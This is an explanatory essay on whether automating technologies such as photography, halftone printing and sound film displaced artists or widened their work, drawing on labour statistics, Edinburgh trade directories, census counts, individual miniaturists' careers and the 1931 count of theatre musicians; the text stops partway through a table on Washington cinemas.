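# Do technologies that automate creative work displace artists or expand their opportunities? Evidence across media

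## What displacement means and how artists are counted

Technologies that automate creative work are machines and programs that do tasks that buyers previously paid artists to do. Photography became a commercial trade in the 1840s and produced likenesses that had previously required a painter or an engraver. Sound recording, sound film, synthesisers and computer animation later took over parts of the work of musicians and animators. Generative AI, software trained on existing works that produces new text, images, sound or video on request, came into wide public use in 2022. Each time, artists feared for their livelihoods, while others expected lower prices to widen the market and the new technology to create new trades. The evidence on these cases varies greatly in quality, and whether the technologies displaced artists or expanded their opportunities depends a good deal on what one counts.

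Displacement means that artists lose paid work because a technology now does all or part of what clients or employers used to pay them for. A painter who no longer sells because customers have switched to the technology is displaced, even if they keep painting. Losing customers for other reasons, such as a recession, is not displacement.

Whether such technologies displace artists or expand their opportunities involves three questions. Did the total amount of paid work grow? Did the incumbents, the artists already working in the trade when the technology arrived, get that work? How was income divided among the people who did the work?

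The answers can conflict. In a hypothetical trade, 100 portrait makers each earn $40,000 a year. Some years after a new machine arrives, 120 people make a living from portraits, a fifth more than before. Half of the incumbents have gone, and the seventy newcomers work in new roles, meaning paid creative or technical jobs that exist because of the technology. Total income has risen from $4 million to $4.8 million and the average is still $40,000, but the twelve best-known people earn $200,000 each, half the total, while the other 108 average about $22,000. Economists call this kind of concentration the superstar effect when it arises because technology lets one performance reach a much larger audience.

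### Why saving labour need not reduce employment

A machine that halves the labour of making a picture halves the need for artists only if customers keep buying the same number of pictures. They usually buy more when the price falls. The price elasticity of demand, written *e* below, is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent.

Let *a* be the hours of labour in one picture, *p* its price and *Q* the number of pictures sold. Suppose that the price moves in proportion to the labour, so that *p* = *ka* with *k* fixed, and that the elasticity is the same at every price, so that *Q* = *Ap*^(−*e*), where *A* is a constant for the size of the market. Total hours of work are then

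*L* = *aQ* = *aA*(*ka*)^(−*e*), which is proportional to *a*^(1−*e*).

Halving *a* multiplies employment by 2^(*e*−1). The table applies this to a trade of 100 artists who each work 2,000 hours a year. Each picture takes ten hours, so together they sell 20,000 pictures a year. The machine cuts the time per picture from ten hours to five.

| Elasticity | Pictures sold afterwards | Artists needed | Change in employment |
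|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28,300 | 71 | −29% |
| 1 | 40,000 | 100 | none |
| 1.5 | 56,600 | 141 | +41% |

An elasticity of 1 is the dividing line because customers then spend the same total as before, for example by buying twice as many pictures at half the price. If elasticity is below 1, a drop in price reduces their total spending, and employment falls with it.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the price falls by the same proportion as the labour. Suppose instead that labour makes up half the price of a picture, and materials, rent and the dealer's margin make up the rest. Halving the labour then cuts the price by only a quarter. At an elasticity of 1.5, sales rise by 54%, but each picture needs half the work, so employment falls by 23%, whereas the simple formula gave a rise of 41%. Employment would stay level only at an elasticity of about 2.4. If the owner of the machine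 keeps the whole saving as profit, the price does not change and the artists lose half their work whatever the elasticity.

Constant elasticity is a simplifying assumption. A family that could afford one portrait may buy five when the price drops and then have enough, so a trade can grow with the first price cuts and shrink with later ones. If the machine does the entire job, sales can multiply without employing anyone from the old trade.

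The formula leaves out several things. It holds hourly pay fixed as part of the constant *k*, but a machine that lets less-trained people do the work may lower pay even as hours rise. It treats the cheap picture and the expensive one as the same product, though buyers may see them as different. It also doesn't track individual artists, so an employment change of zero could mean that all hundred kept their jobs or that sixty left and sixty newcomers replaced them.

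### Telling an effect from a coincidence

In May 2005 American employers had 50,410 musicians and singers on their payrolls, according to *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005*. Twenty years later they had 36,180, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). This 28% fall is well outside the sampling error of the 2005 figure, which had a relative standard error of 3.9%.

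A before-and-after count can't show whether streaming or software instruments caused the decline, because it combines the effects of everything that happened between the two dates. Those twenty years included a financial crisis and a pandemic that closed concert halls. Some employers may also have moved players from the payroll to freelance contracts, which takes them out of this survey without ending their work, and the agency changed its method of estimation. The mean hourly wage rose from $25.16 to $60.46, far faster than prices. This could be because the worst-paid jobs left the payroll, but there are other possible explanations. To isolate the effect of one technology, a researcher needs to estimate what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe directly.

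Difference-in-differences is a common way to construct such an estimate. The researcher takes the change in an affected group and subtracts the change in a similar, less affected group over the same period. Suppose photographic studios open in some towns and not in others, and that the number of portrait painters moves as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
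| Towns with a studio | 200 | 150 | −50 |
| Towns without a studio | 160 | 140 | −20 |

The estimate is −50 − (−20) = −30 painters. A researcher who counted painters only in the studio towns, before and after, would have attributed all fifty losses to photography, including the twenty or so that would probably have happened anyway. One who compared the two groups only at the later date would have found ten more painters in the studio towns and might have concluded that photography helped.

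The subtraction works only if the number of painters in the two groups of towns would have changed in parallel without the studios. Researchers cannot prove this, but they can check whether the groups changed in parallel in earlier years. They also have to choose whether "parallel" means an equal change in number or in percentage. If painters in the studio towns had declined by the same percentage as the others, 12.5%, their number would have fallen to 175, and the estimated loss would be 25 instead of 30.

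Leakage between the groups is a harder problem. Suppose the second row includes ten painters who lost their customers to photography and moved to towns without a studio. Without them, the number there would have fallen by thirty, to 130. If the studio towns would also have lost thirty painters had photography never arrived, they would have gone from 200 to 170, and the two groups would have had 300 painters in total. The actual total is 290, so photography reduced the number of painters by ten, a third of the estimate. Studios could also sell by post to towns without one, which would make the estimate too small.

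When a technology reaches everyone at once, there is no unaffected group to use for comparison. Studies of AI often compare more and less affected occupations instead, sorting them by an exposure index, which scores how many of an occupation's tasks a technology could perform or assist. *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, for instance, cites an index by Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans. This kind of comparison shows whether the more exposed group did worse than the less exposed one, but not whether paid work grew or shrank overall, because both groups may have gained or lost together.

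### What each kind of record counts

All of these methods need numbers to start from, and the numbers come from records that people kept for other purposes.

The main sources for the nineteenth century are trade directories and censuses. A directory was a commercial list of businesses with names, trades and addresses, often reissued every year or two. A historian can follow one miniature painter from volume to volume and see whether he turns up later under "photographers". Few other sources from the period provide as much information about incumbents. However, directories listed proprietors and left out most of their assistants and pupils. A name may disappear because the proprietor went bankrupt, but also because he died, retired or moved to another town.

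A census covers the assistants and the self-employed as well, but it is normally taken only every ten years. If a machine drives most workers out of a trade in three years, the difference between the counts before and after also reflects whatever else affected the trade that decade. People also described their own occupations, and clerks had to put new trades under old headings until someone revised the list. Part of a new occupation's apparent growth can therefore come from better labelling.

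Union records are much more frequent. Researchers can use membership rolls and dues to date a collapse to the month, and where a union takes a percentage of the fee for each engagement, its accounts also track earnings. But these records cover only members, and membership does not reliably show who is working. Some players keep paying dues through years without an engagement, hoping for one, while others lapse because they cannot afford the dues or have found steady work that the union does not cover.

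Modern national statistics rely mainly on two sources. One is a payroll survey, which asks employers how many people they employ in each occupation and at what wage. In the United States, the Bureau of Labor Statistics samples about 1.1 million establishments, of which roughly two-thirds respond. The survey excludes the self-employed, partners in unincorporated firms, household workers and unpaid family workers. It is also slow to reflect sudden changes. The May 2025 estimates combine six rounds of replies, the oldest from November 2022. The agency updates wages and each establishment's total headcount to the current date, but its data on the mix of occupations within a firm may be two and a half years old.

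A household survey asks people about their own work, so it can include the self-employed. The monthly American survey counts people as employed if they did at least one hour of paid work in the reference week, and its main tables classify each person only by their main job. Its sample is far smaller than the payroll survey's, which limits the detail available for small occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes no breakdown by sex or race for occupations with fewer than 50,000 people, including actors and dancers. The 2025 averages cover only eleven months because the government shutdown stopped collection in October, and the bureau warns that they are not strictly comparable with those of other years.

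Neither survey is built to follow one artist through a career. For that, researchers need tax records or censuses linked person by person.

Platform data are the logs of websites where artists post, sell or take commissions. They record each listing, price and sale by day, so a researcher can see what changed in the week a new tool arrived. But each site's logs cover only that marketplace. An illustrator who stops taking orders there may have lost her clients or moved them to another site or private correspondence. One person may also have several accounts. Many of these sites mix professionals with hobbyists, and a rise in uploads is not evidence that artists are earning more.

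In volunteer surveys, a union or association invites artists to describe their experience. These surveys can collect information that no official form does, such as whether a client cancelled a job and whether the client gave a machine as the reason. They are also often the quickest evidence available. But artists with a grievance have more reason to respond, and those who have already left the trade are the least likely to receive the invitation. A finding that 30% of respondents lost work therefore cannot be taken as an estimate for the whole profession.

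### Why artists are hard to count

Self-employment is the most obvious difficulty in counting artists. Self-employed workers held 47% of the 169,800 jobs for musicians and singers in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' occupational profile *Musicians and Singers*. They held 58% of the 53,400 jobs for craft and fine artists in 2025, according to the Bureau's *Craft and Fine Artists*. The pay figures in both profiles exclude self-employed workers because they come from the payroll survey.

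Many artists also hold more than one job at a time. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, painters and craft workers do so because it may be difficult to live on sales of their art alone. Musicians may work full time in other occupations and play part time. In a federal table, the *National Employment Matrix, employment by industry, occupation, and percent distribution*, musicians and singers held 96,049 self-employed jobs in 2006. Of these, 27,498 were second jobs, equal to about one in seven of all jobs for musicians and singers.

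Displacement may first affect people who do artistic work as a second job, and a household survey that records main occupations can miss it. In such a survey, a violinist who teaches in a school for 25 hours a week and plays at weddings for ten is counted as a teacher. If couples in her county all switch to recorded music, she loses a good part of her income, but the number of musicians counted stays the same.

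Irregular work also makes pay hard to interpret. The median hourly wage for musicians on payrolls was $47.80 in May 2025, nearly twice the $24.51 for all occupations. At that rate, a musician would earn more than $99,000 in a full-time year of 2,080 hours, but about $19,000 working ten paid hours a week for forty weeks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes no annual wage for musicians because they generally do not work full time all year.

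These figures exclude practice, auditions, unsold paintings and songs written in the hope of a sale. If a musician loses paid work but keeps playing for free, the supply of music may not appear to fall.

Unemployment rates are a poor measure of displacement in artistic occupations. In 2025 the rate was 4.6% for musicians and singers, slightly above the 4.3% for all workers, and 26.8% for actors, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages*. A musician who drives a delivery van between engagements counts as an employed driver, and one who has given up looking for any work is no longer counted in the labour force or the unemployment rate. People who have left the trade for good appear in another occupation's figures, if at all, so a count of working artists after a technology arrives includes only those who stayed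 or joined.

### Musicians in two surveys

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' payroll survey found 36,180 musicians and singers in May 2025. The agency's household survey found an average of 167,000 over 2025, more than four and a half times as many. The gap varies widely across creative trades.

| Occupation, United States, 2025 | Payroll survey | Household survey | Household count ÷ payroll count |
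|---|---|---|---|
| Musicians and singers | 36,180 | 167,000 | 4.6 |
| Photographers | 51,760 | 216,000 | 4.2 |
| Artists and related workers | 95,780 | 302,000 | 3.2 |
| Graphic designers | 197,830 | 285,000 | 1.4 |
| Actors | 55,000 | 43,000 | 0.8 |

Self-employment explains only part of the difference for musicians. If self-employed musicians hold 47% of the 169,800 jobs in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' profile, about 90,000 jobs with an employer remain, still two and a half times the payroll count. Churches are the most likely explanation for the bulk of the remaining difference. The profile places 35% of the jobs, about 59,000, in religious, civic and similar organisations. The payroll survey draws its sample from state unemployment insurance files, and American law does not require churches to take part in that insurance. Subtracting those jobs as well leaves about 31,000, close to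 the payroll survey's count.

The profile's 169,800 is close to the household survey's 167,000 partly by luck, because the profile counts jobs, including second jobs, while the household survey counts people by their main job. Grundy's *Census Bureau Records Demographic and Business Data* reports 128,001 musicians and singers for 2021 from another household survey, the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. That figure is for a different year, when the pandemic was still reducing activity at some venues, so the gap between 128,001 and 167,000 cannot be used to measure recovery.

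The pattern is reversed for actors, with more acting jobs on payrolls than people who call acting their main work. Film and theatre companies commonly hire actors as employees for short jobs, so a waiter who acts for two weeks in May can appear on a studio's payroll while the household survey records him as a waiter.

The choice of survey can decide what a study finds. If an animation studio dismisses 100 artists and hires them back as contractors, the payroll count falls by 100 but the household count doesn't change. Adobe's *The Economic State of Creative Professions* (2026), a compilation of federal data, gives two official counts of fine artists: 11,220 in the payroll survey and 26,500 in the 2024 base for employment projections, which includes the self-employed. The median wage of those on payrolls fell by 8.4% between May 2024 and May 2025, from $60,560 to $55,490, but Adobe advises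 against reading much into one year's change in so small a sample. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has since put the number of fine artists' jobs in 2025 at 28,900. That would be 9% growth from 2024, in the same year that the median wage fell, but revised estimates could account for much of the increase.

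## Photography, portrait painters and engravers

A portrait miniature was a small likeness, usually in watercolour on ivory, that its owner could wear or keep in a pocket case. One by the London painter Adolphus Wing, made around 1846, measures two inches by one and five-eighths. Many were private keepsakes. *Portraiture in Sussex*, Orams and Simkin's study of miniature painters with links to the county, reproduces a pair from 1842 of an engaged couple from Worthing.

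According to *Can Computers Create Art?* (2018), only aristocrats and the very wealthy could have their portraits painted. This is probably too narrow for miniatures, since the man in the Worthing pair later managed a branch bank. Charles Basebe, who worked in London and Brighton, painted clergymen and gentlemen as well as Prince Albert. People with less to spend could buy silhouettes, which some miniaturists also sold.

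The daguerreotype, the first commercially successful kind of photograph, reached the public in 1839. Each one was a unique image on a polished metal plate. It competed directly with the miniature, and according to the Metropolitan Museum of Art, American sellers put both in the same velvet-lined pocket-size cases. Painters could still offer colour, but photographers were much faster. *Miniatures and the Photograph*, a collector's essay, cites Henry Pollock of Baltimore, who said he made 5,500 likenesses a year, when few miniature painters made more than 100. On those figures, portrait sales would have to rise 55-fold before the trade needed as many photographers as it had needed miniaturists. However, Pollock was describing his own business, and his total may include assistants' work.

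Paper prints made portraits cheaper still, because a photographer with a glass negative could print as many copies as the sitter wanted. Cartes de visite, paper prints of about two inches by three and a half mounted on card, became a craze in the 1860s, and middle-class families who had never commissioned a painting bought them.

### Edinburgh's directories

The best local record of what followed is on EdinPhoto, a website about Edinburgh's photographic history. Its *Edinburgh Trades* counts the businesses in the Edinburgh and Leith Post Office directories at ten-year intervals.

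| Year | Photographers | Miniature painters | Portrait painters | Artists | Engravers and lithographic printers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 0 | 12 | 26 | 12 | 49 |
| 1850 | 2 | 9 | 28 | 8 | 70 |
| 1860 | 27 | 8 | 21 | 33 | 74 |
| 1870 | 41 | 3 | 24 | 44 | 83 |
| 1880 | 43 | 4 | 31 | 78 | 113 |
| 1890 | 52 | 2 | 28 | 131 | 119 |
| 1900 | 57 | 4 | 16 | 128 | 116 |
| 1910 | 63 | 6 | 13 | 139 | 103 |
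| 1920 | 56 | 4 | 11 | 100 | 69 |
| 1930 | 27 | 1 | 1 | 81 | 36 |
| 1940 | 22 | 1 | 3 | 38 | 25 |

The number of miniature painters fell by three-quarters in thirty years, but unevenly. During the 1850s, the number of photographers rose from 2 to 27, while the city lost only one miniaturist. The sharpest drop in miniaturists, from 8 to 3, came in the 1860s, which suggests that cheap paper portraits displaced more of them than the daguerreotype did. But with numbers this small, a couple of deaths or retirements could produce the same pattern.

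Portrait painters, who mostly painted larger pictures, did much better. There were 26 in 1840 and 28 in 1890, and their number stayed between 21 and 31 in between. The total number of businesses selling likenesses more than doubled, from 38 to 82. All of this growth was in photography, while the number of painters of all kinds fell from 38 to 30.

The number of portrait painters held steady while the city grew, which was a relative decline. Between 1840 and 1890, the number of boot and shoe makers in the same directories rose by 76% and the number of printers doubled. If portrait painters had kept pace with the shoemakers, there would have been about 46 of them in 1890. The comparison is crude because nobody knows whether demand for painted portraits would have grown like demand for boots without photography.

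The fall after 1890 is harder to interpret. Landscape painters, whom EdinPhoto counts separately, also went from ten in 1890 to none in 1920, though photographers were not obviously taking their customers. Some painters of both kinds may have moved to the general heading "artists", which was still growing in 1910. Photographers' numbers then fell from 63 in 1910 to 22 in 1940. Shoemakers declined by a similar proportion, so a broader change was affecting small businesses.

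The table covers one city and leaves out incomes and assistants, and a painter who also took photographs might appear under both headings. It gives totals without names, so it can't show whether any of the nine miniaturists' businesses that disappeared by 1870 had become photographic studios.

Directories also missed people. Kelly's directory of Sussex for 1899 lists one name under "miniature painters", but Orams and Simkin list at least five other miniaturists with Sussex addresses who were active around that year. If Edinburgh's directories were as incomplete, the counts of two and four in the table's later rows may be well below the true figures.

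### Photographers and artists in the census

The table below combines national census figures from the report on the 1861 census of England and Wales, reproduced in Vision of Britain's *Occupations of the People*, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Report on Occupations* for 1900. The figure for painters comes from Ditto Books' *Alphabetical and classified arrangement of the occupations of the males and females*, a transcription of the 1861 tables.

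| | England and Wales, 1851 | England and Wales, 1861 | United States, 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographers | 45 | 2,534 | 27,029 |
| Painters (US: artists and art teachers) | – | 5,490 | 24,902 |
| Engravers | 4,948 | 4,715 | 11,156 |
| Lithographers | 1,393 | 2,912 | 7,956 |

The number of photographers in England and Wales increased 56-fold between 1851 and 1861. Census officials thought people described their occupations more precisely in 1861 than before, which may explain some of the increase but could hardly explain most of it. Painters still outnumbered photographers by more than two to one in 1861. In 1900, the United States had more photographers than artists and art teachers combined.

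The two countries' figures cannot be read as a single series. Even within the United States, the U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparative Occupation Statistics 1870-1930* warns that counts from before 1910 are often only roughly comparable with later ones. The columns are good evidence that photography became a large occupation, but poor evidence of how its growth affected painters.

The officials of 1861 understood that a machine can either increase or reduce employment. They noted that machinery had reduced the number of weavers, but that the cotton industry had hired more workers because lower prices brought its goods "within the reach of innumerable customers". This argument, that demand is elastic, is now also applied to AI. Photography likewise reduced the number of miniaturists but increased the total number of people who made portraits for a living.

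Women were less well represented in the new trade than in painting. In 1861 they made up 7% of photographers and 16% of painters. They made up a third of the 344 people who coloured prints and maps.

### Retouching, colouring and running a studio

Photography created several kinds of work for people who could draw and paint. Early photographs had no colour, and sitters disliked blemishes and blank backgrounds. Studios therefore paid retouchers to correct the image and colourists to tint it by hand. According to EdinPhoto, several Edinburgh photographers offered portraits "finished in oils, watercolours or crayons".

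In September 1853 Alfred Reindel, who coloured photographs in London for a living, signed a contract with Anton Schell, a 21-year-old from Frankfurt, to "retouch and perfect" portraits. Reindel paid for Schell's journey to England and hired him for five years, then extended the agreement to 1861. His decision to recruit from Germany on these terms suggests that he could not easily find the skill in London, or at least not at the wage he wanted to pay. Colouring photographs gave Schell a way into both photography and portrait painting. He left Reindel early, which led to a court case, and by about 1861 he had his own photographic studio in Pimlico. He later worked in Brighton as a portrait painter and exhibited a miniature at the Royal Academy in 1894.

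Fine Books & Collections' *Creative Destruction and the Photography Revolution* goes further and claims that most portrait painters ended up hand-colouring photographs. It quotes *Harper's Weekly*, which wrote in 1857 that the portrait painter's vocation was "not gone but modified". But the article doesn't say how many painters made the move, and it gives no prices. The claim also fits poorly with Edinburgh, where as many businesses were listed under "portrait painters" in 1890 as in 1850. Colouring was a common occupation, but nobody has shown that most portrait painters took it up or that it paid as well as their old work.

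### What individual miniaturists did

Orams and Simkin follow miniaturists through censuses, directories, exhibition catalogues and newspapers, and their biographies provide what the Edinburgh table lacks.

Edwin Dalton Smith had been painting miniatures in London since about 1830. In 1857, in his mid-fifties, he opened a photographic studio in Old Bond Street to supplement his income. He exhibited his last miniature at the Royal Academy in 1866 and three years later took over another photographic studio, in Brighton. After his wife died in 1872, he sold the Brighton studio and apparently went back to painting. Smith worked as a photographer for about fifteen years, but the censuses of 1861, 1871 and 1881 describe him as an artist, a portrait painter and a miniature painter, so those entries alone don't show that photography affected his career.

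Adolphus Wing was about forty when he made the same move. He had been travelling to seaside resorts to find sitters, and in 1863 he set up as a photographer in Piccadilly. His advertisements called him a "miniature painter", presumably to distinguish him from rivals with no training in art, and offered to photograph invalids at home. At the end of 1867 he moved to apparently cheaper premises in Kentish Town, and the following year he went bankrupt. The bankruptcy may not have been due to photography, since his wife had just died and he had a large family to support. He kept the studio going until 1871, then returned to calling himself an artist. In 1901, in his late seventies, he was again a "miniature painter".

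Daniel Byrne never changed trade. Brighton records list him as a miniature painter from 1861 until at least 1881, and he exhibited for more than forty years. The number of customers he had is unknown.

Richard Buckner began with miniatures in Sussex, studied in Rome and moved upmarket to large portraits in the 1840s. Queen Victoria was among his clients, and by the early 1860s he was reportedly earning more than £6,000 a year. Photography was still uncommon in England when he switched to large portraits, so he may have done so for other reasons. Basebe, who had also painted for the royal circle, kept exhibiting portraits and miniatures until 1879 and left less than £300 when he died. Estates and incomes aren't directly comparable, but the contrast illustrates how a count of portrait painters can hide large differences in their financial success.

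In Basebe's family, the next generation changed trade. Four of his sons worked as photographers at some point, in Watford, Cambridge, Worthing and elsewhere. A trade can shrink this way without anyone losing a job, if the existing practitioners carry on and their children choose other work.

These careers are not a representative sample. *Portraiture in Sussex* is part of a website on the history of photography, so it is more likely to feature miniaturists who became photographers. Those who became clerks or shopkeepers left fewer traces. The Metropolitan Museum of Art says that many American miniaturists abandoned the art after 1839, while others coloured photographs or sold both miniatures and photographs, but it gives no numbers for any of these groups.

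Painted miniatures came back into fashion in the 1890s. By then few of the earlier miniaturists were still working, and the orders went largely to newcomers. Orams and Simkin list more than thirty miniaturists with Sussex connections who were first active in 1880 or later, most of them women. Kelly's directory listed only one of them in 1899, Arthur Esme Collings. He was a photographer who had taken up miniatures around 1897, and a specialist believes he painted at least one of his miniatures over a photograph. Americans also sent photographs to France and Germany for painters there to copy onto ivory or porcelain, according to *Miniatures and the Photograph*.

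### Engravers and the halftone

Engravers faced a different threat, photomechanical printing. Before it, a magazine that wanted a picture on the same page as its text usually needed a wood engraver. An artist supplied a drawing, and the engraver cut away the parts of a hardwood block that were to stay white. The remaining raised lines took ink like metal type, so a printer could lock the block and the type into one press. The engraver had to turn every grey wash into lines or dots by hand, and a large picture could take days.

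The census officials of 1861 already thought that photography had "interfered with engraving", although they called the loss inconsiderable. The number of engravers had fallen by 233, or 5%, in ten years, while the number of photographers had risen by more than ten times that amount. The number of lithographers, who printed from drawings on stone, doubled over the same decade, so some of the engravers' lost business may have gone to lithography.

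The halftone process, which spread through commercial printing from the 1880s, replaced the engraver's hand cutting with photography and etching. The operator photographed a picture through a glass screen ruled with fine lines, which broke its greys into dots, large in the dark areas and small in the light ones. He then transferred the dots to a metal plate with a light-sensitive coating and etched away the metal between them with acid. The raised dots printed alongside type and blended into greys at a normal reading distance. The process also created new roles for camera operators, etchers, and finishers who touched up the plates by hand.

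The available counts are consistent with a decline in engraving after that, but they do not separate engravers from lithographic printers. In Edinburgh, engraving and lithographic printing businesses fell from 119 in 1890 to 103 in 1910, while printers rose from 125 to 137. Between 1910 and 1940, the number of engraving and lithographic businesses fell by three-quarters, while the number of printers fell by only a third. A general slump in printing therefore cannot fully explain the decline in engraving and lithography.

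The Edinburgh figures are hard to use, however, because they combine engraving with lithography. In England and Wales, the combined number of engravers and lithographers grew by 20% between 1851 and 1861 even though the number of engravers fell. A similar rise in lithography could have hidden an early collapse of wood engraving in Edinburgh. The American census counted engravers separately and recorded 11,156 in 1900, so the occupation as a whole had survived the first years of the halftone. But the census did not separate wood engravers from those who worked in metal, so it does not show how many wood engravers remained.

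Illustrators had good reason to welcome halftone printing at first. A halftone plate could reproduce a wash drawing or a painting without an engraver redrawing it, and publishers who saved the engraver's fee could afford more pictures. Halftone could therefore raise demand for illustrators while displacing engravers. But it worked just as well for photographs, and once editors could print photographs cheaply, they had less need to commission drawings, especially of news events.

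The main counts do not separate illustrators from other artists, so it is uncertain how much illustrators gained and for how long. The American census of 1900 put "artists and teachers of art" on one line and "designers, draftsmen, and inventors" on another. In Edinburgh, the number listed under "artists" rose from 78 in 1880 to 139 in 1910, then fell to 38 by 1940. This could reflect a boom in illustration followed by competition from photographs, but it could also reflect changes in the market for oil paintings or in how people labelled themselves.

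### The claim that photography freed painters

Many accounts say photography was good for painting. *Dream machine* (2026), an essay on AI and the creative economy, calls miniaturists the group "most immediately wiped out", but accepts the standard view that photography "liberated painting from the burden of representation". On this view, painters were free to explore colour, light and eventually abstraction because cameras could supply accurate likenesses.

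This may be right as art history, but it is a claim about style, and much of the debate from that time that people cite for it was also about style. Charles Baudelaire's complaint in 1859 that photography would "supplant or corrupt" art was about the public's taste. The painter Paul Delaroche's supposed remark that painting was dead is almost certainly apocryphal, according to *Dream machine*, but he did write that the daguerreotype rendered the arts an immense service.

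The painters who benefited from this freedom were different from those who lost their sitters. Claude Monet, for example, was born in 1840, a year after the daguerreotype appeared, and never had an established portrait business. The new style also did not provide a good living at first. In a study of the Paris art market, Etro, Marchesi and Stepanova describe the Impressionists as struggling to sell their work for much of their careers.

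No econometric study appears to have measured photography's effect on the employment or earnings of painters. Economists have studied French painters of the period for other purposes. *The Lives of the Painters of Modern Life* uses auction sales of work by 50 leading artists to estimate how a painting's value varied with the painter's age when he made it. Artists born before 1850, such as Manet and Degas, typically produced their most valuable work late in life, while those born later, such as Picasso, more often produced it early. These results are weak evidence of how ordinary painters lived, because the sample consists of artists who became famous and the auction price goes to whoever owns the picture.

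Etro and colleagues address livelihoods more directly, because they try to explain why the Impressionists' prices eventually rose. Their difference-in-differences analysis examines the French government's decision in 1880 to give up control of the Salon, the official exhibition that had dominated the market, rather than the arrival of photography. Private exhibitions multiplied, and buyers began to turn from established academic painters to outsiders. If that explanation is correct, the Impressionists owed much of their income to a change in exhibition policy four decades after the daguerreotype.

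## Sound film and cinema musicians

Engravers lost work to photography over several decades, but sound film displaced about half of America's theatre musicians in two years. The musicians' union recorded the decline in its accounts.

Live music, lectures and sound effects regularly accompanied silent films (Kalinak, *Sound*, 2015). In a small cinema, a pianist or organist watched the screen and chose or improvised music to suit each scene. Large theatres had orchestras. Because the film arrived without music, every theatre had to hire and pay its own players for every week of showings.

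An earlier technology, the moving picture, had created these jobs. In Britain, cinemas may have employed musicians who would otherwise have lost work as music-hall audiences shrank, according to Izod's *Screen Tests*, a short history of the British Musicians' Union and sound film.

*Start Talking and Stop Moving* (2022), from The History of the Twentieth Century, points out that sound recording and moving pictures both appeared in the late nineteenth century, yet silent films lasted until the late 1920s. Engineers had to make recorded sound loud enough to fill a theatre and keep it in step with the picture. Warner Bros.'s Vitaphone system played the sound from a disc on a turntable synchronized with the projector. It worked, but a jumping needle or a missing piece of film put the sound out of step. Rival systems, such as Fox's Movietone, prevented this by putting the sound on the film itself,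 as a narrow track beside the pictures. A lamp shone through the track onto a photoelectric cell, which turned the changing light into an electric current for the amplifier and loudspeakers.

With either system, an orchestra could record a score once, and every theatre with the equipment could play it. *Don Juan*, which Warner Bros. released in August 1926, had a recorded score but no spoken dialogue. The Saturday Evening Post's *Speaking Up For the Talkies in 1929* (2014) reprints a prediction that sound films would bring small-town audiences full orchestras and famous singers in place of a theatre organ or piano.

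Replacing musicians with sound equipment saved large theatres far more than small ones. A fifteen-piece orchestra could cost nearly $50,000 a year and sound equipment between $9,000 and $15,000, according to *Music History* (2010), an article in Allegro, the New York musicians' union magazine. A theatre that dismissed such an orchestra recovered the cost of the equipment in two to four months. A small cinema with one pianist at $40 a week saved only about $2,100 a year, so even the cheapest equipment took more than four years to pay for itself. Small cinemas probably converted mainly to keep their customers, and some that could not afford to convert closed.

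### The 1931 count of theatre musicians

In August 1931 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published an inquiry into technology and employment in the amusement industry. Its main evidence came from the American Federation of Musicians, the national union, which required working members to pay 2% of their earnings into a defence fund. The union's treasurer reported how many theatre musicians had paid.

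| Financial year | Theatre musicians paying the levy | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1928–29 | 19,780 | – |
| 1929–30 | 13,860 | −5,920 (−30%) |
| 1930–31 | 9,795 | −4,065 (−29%) |

Half of the jobs disappeared in two years. The Bureau printed the total loss as 9,885, but the subtraction gives 9,985. *The Birth of the Talkies*, a film history, repeats the Bureau's number. The union's New York branch reported a similar fall, from 3,200 theatre musicians in 1928 to 1,500 in 1931, or 53%.

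The levy accounts record people who earned money in theatres, but *Labor Troubles*, a history of film workers in the same period, reports that the great majority of small-town musicians did not belong to a union, so the national loss was probably larger. The series also starts late, since 1,300 theatres already had sound by January 1929. Allegro puts the number of musicians in cinema pits at about 22,000 in 1926. The accounts could also overstate displacement, because a player who left the union for a lower-paid non-union job would appear displaced.

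The Bureau distinguished three types of theatre in its inquiry. "De luxe" houses, such as the Roxy in New York, had orchestras of 50 to 75 players that gave concerts and accompanied variety acts as well as films. Theatres that combined films with vaudeville, the American variety show, had 7 to about 40. Cinemas that showed only films had one to seven.

According to the Bureau, sound displaced musicians only in cinemas without stage acts, where they had nothing but the film to accompany. Theatres with singers and dancers still needed an orchestra for the stage show, even if a soundtrack now accompanied the film. Film-only cinemas were by far the most common type of theatre, which is why so many musicians lost their jobs even though the largest orchestras survived.

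That protection lasted only as long as the live acts. Nearly 1,000 vaudeville theatres were operating in 1922, but by 1931 the Palace in New York was the only one left on the top circuit. Owners had converted the others to cinemas. Some kept a few acts between films, but when business weakened they cut the acts first, along with the musicians and stagehands.

### The projectionists' gains

Sound improved the position of projectionists. A silent projector typically needed one operator and a boy to help him, but most union agreements required two licensed operators for a sound projector. The projectionists' union, which also represented stagehands and studio mechanics, grew from 24,342 members in 1926 to about 32,000 in 1931, and its president attributed the entire increase to projectionists. In New York, operators earned from $85 to more than $150 a week.

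The five large theatre chains claimed that sound had added more operators than the roughly 10,000 musicians it had displaced. This is doubtful, because the operators' union had grown by fewer than 7,700. The additional licensed operator also replaced a boy who had worked as a helper, so there were still two people in the booth. Some of the union's growth may have come from helpers who joined when they became operators.

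The Bureau found that the additional projectionists had not been musicians, and the two unions had no arrangement for moving people from one job to the other. The projectionists' advantage also faded. Their agreements began to expire in August 1930, and those in New York accepted a 25% pay cut over two years, according to *Labor Troubles*. More reliable equipment and standard sound levels had made the job easier.

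### What happened in Washington

In November 1931 the Bureau published a closer study of Washington, D.C. It chose the city because it believed the Depression had affected Washington less than any other city of its size, and because every cinema there now had sound. The theatres had installed sound equipment between December 1927 and the middle of 1930. Most of the musicians kept their jobs until October 1930, when a new agreement between their union and the theatre owners permitted job cuts.

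The table gives the number of permanent musicians in each group of theatres. Eight relief players also lost their work.

| Theatres | Number of theatres | Musicians before | Musicians after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downtown, films and live acts | 3 | 78 | 61 |
| Downtown, first-class, films only | 5 | 58 | 8 |
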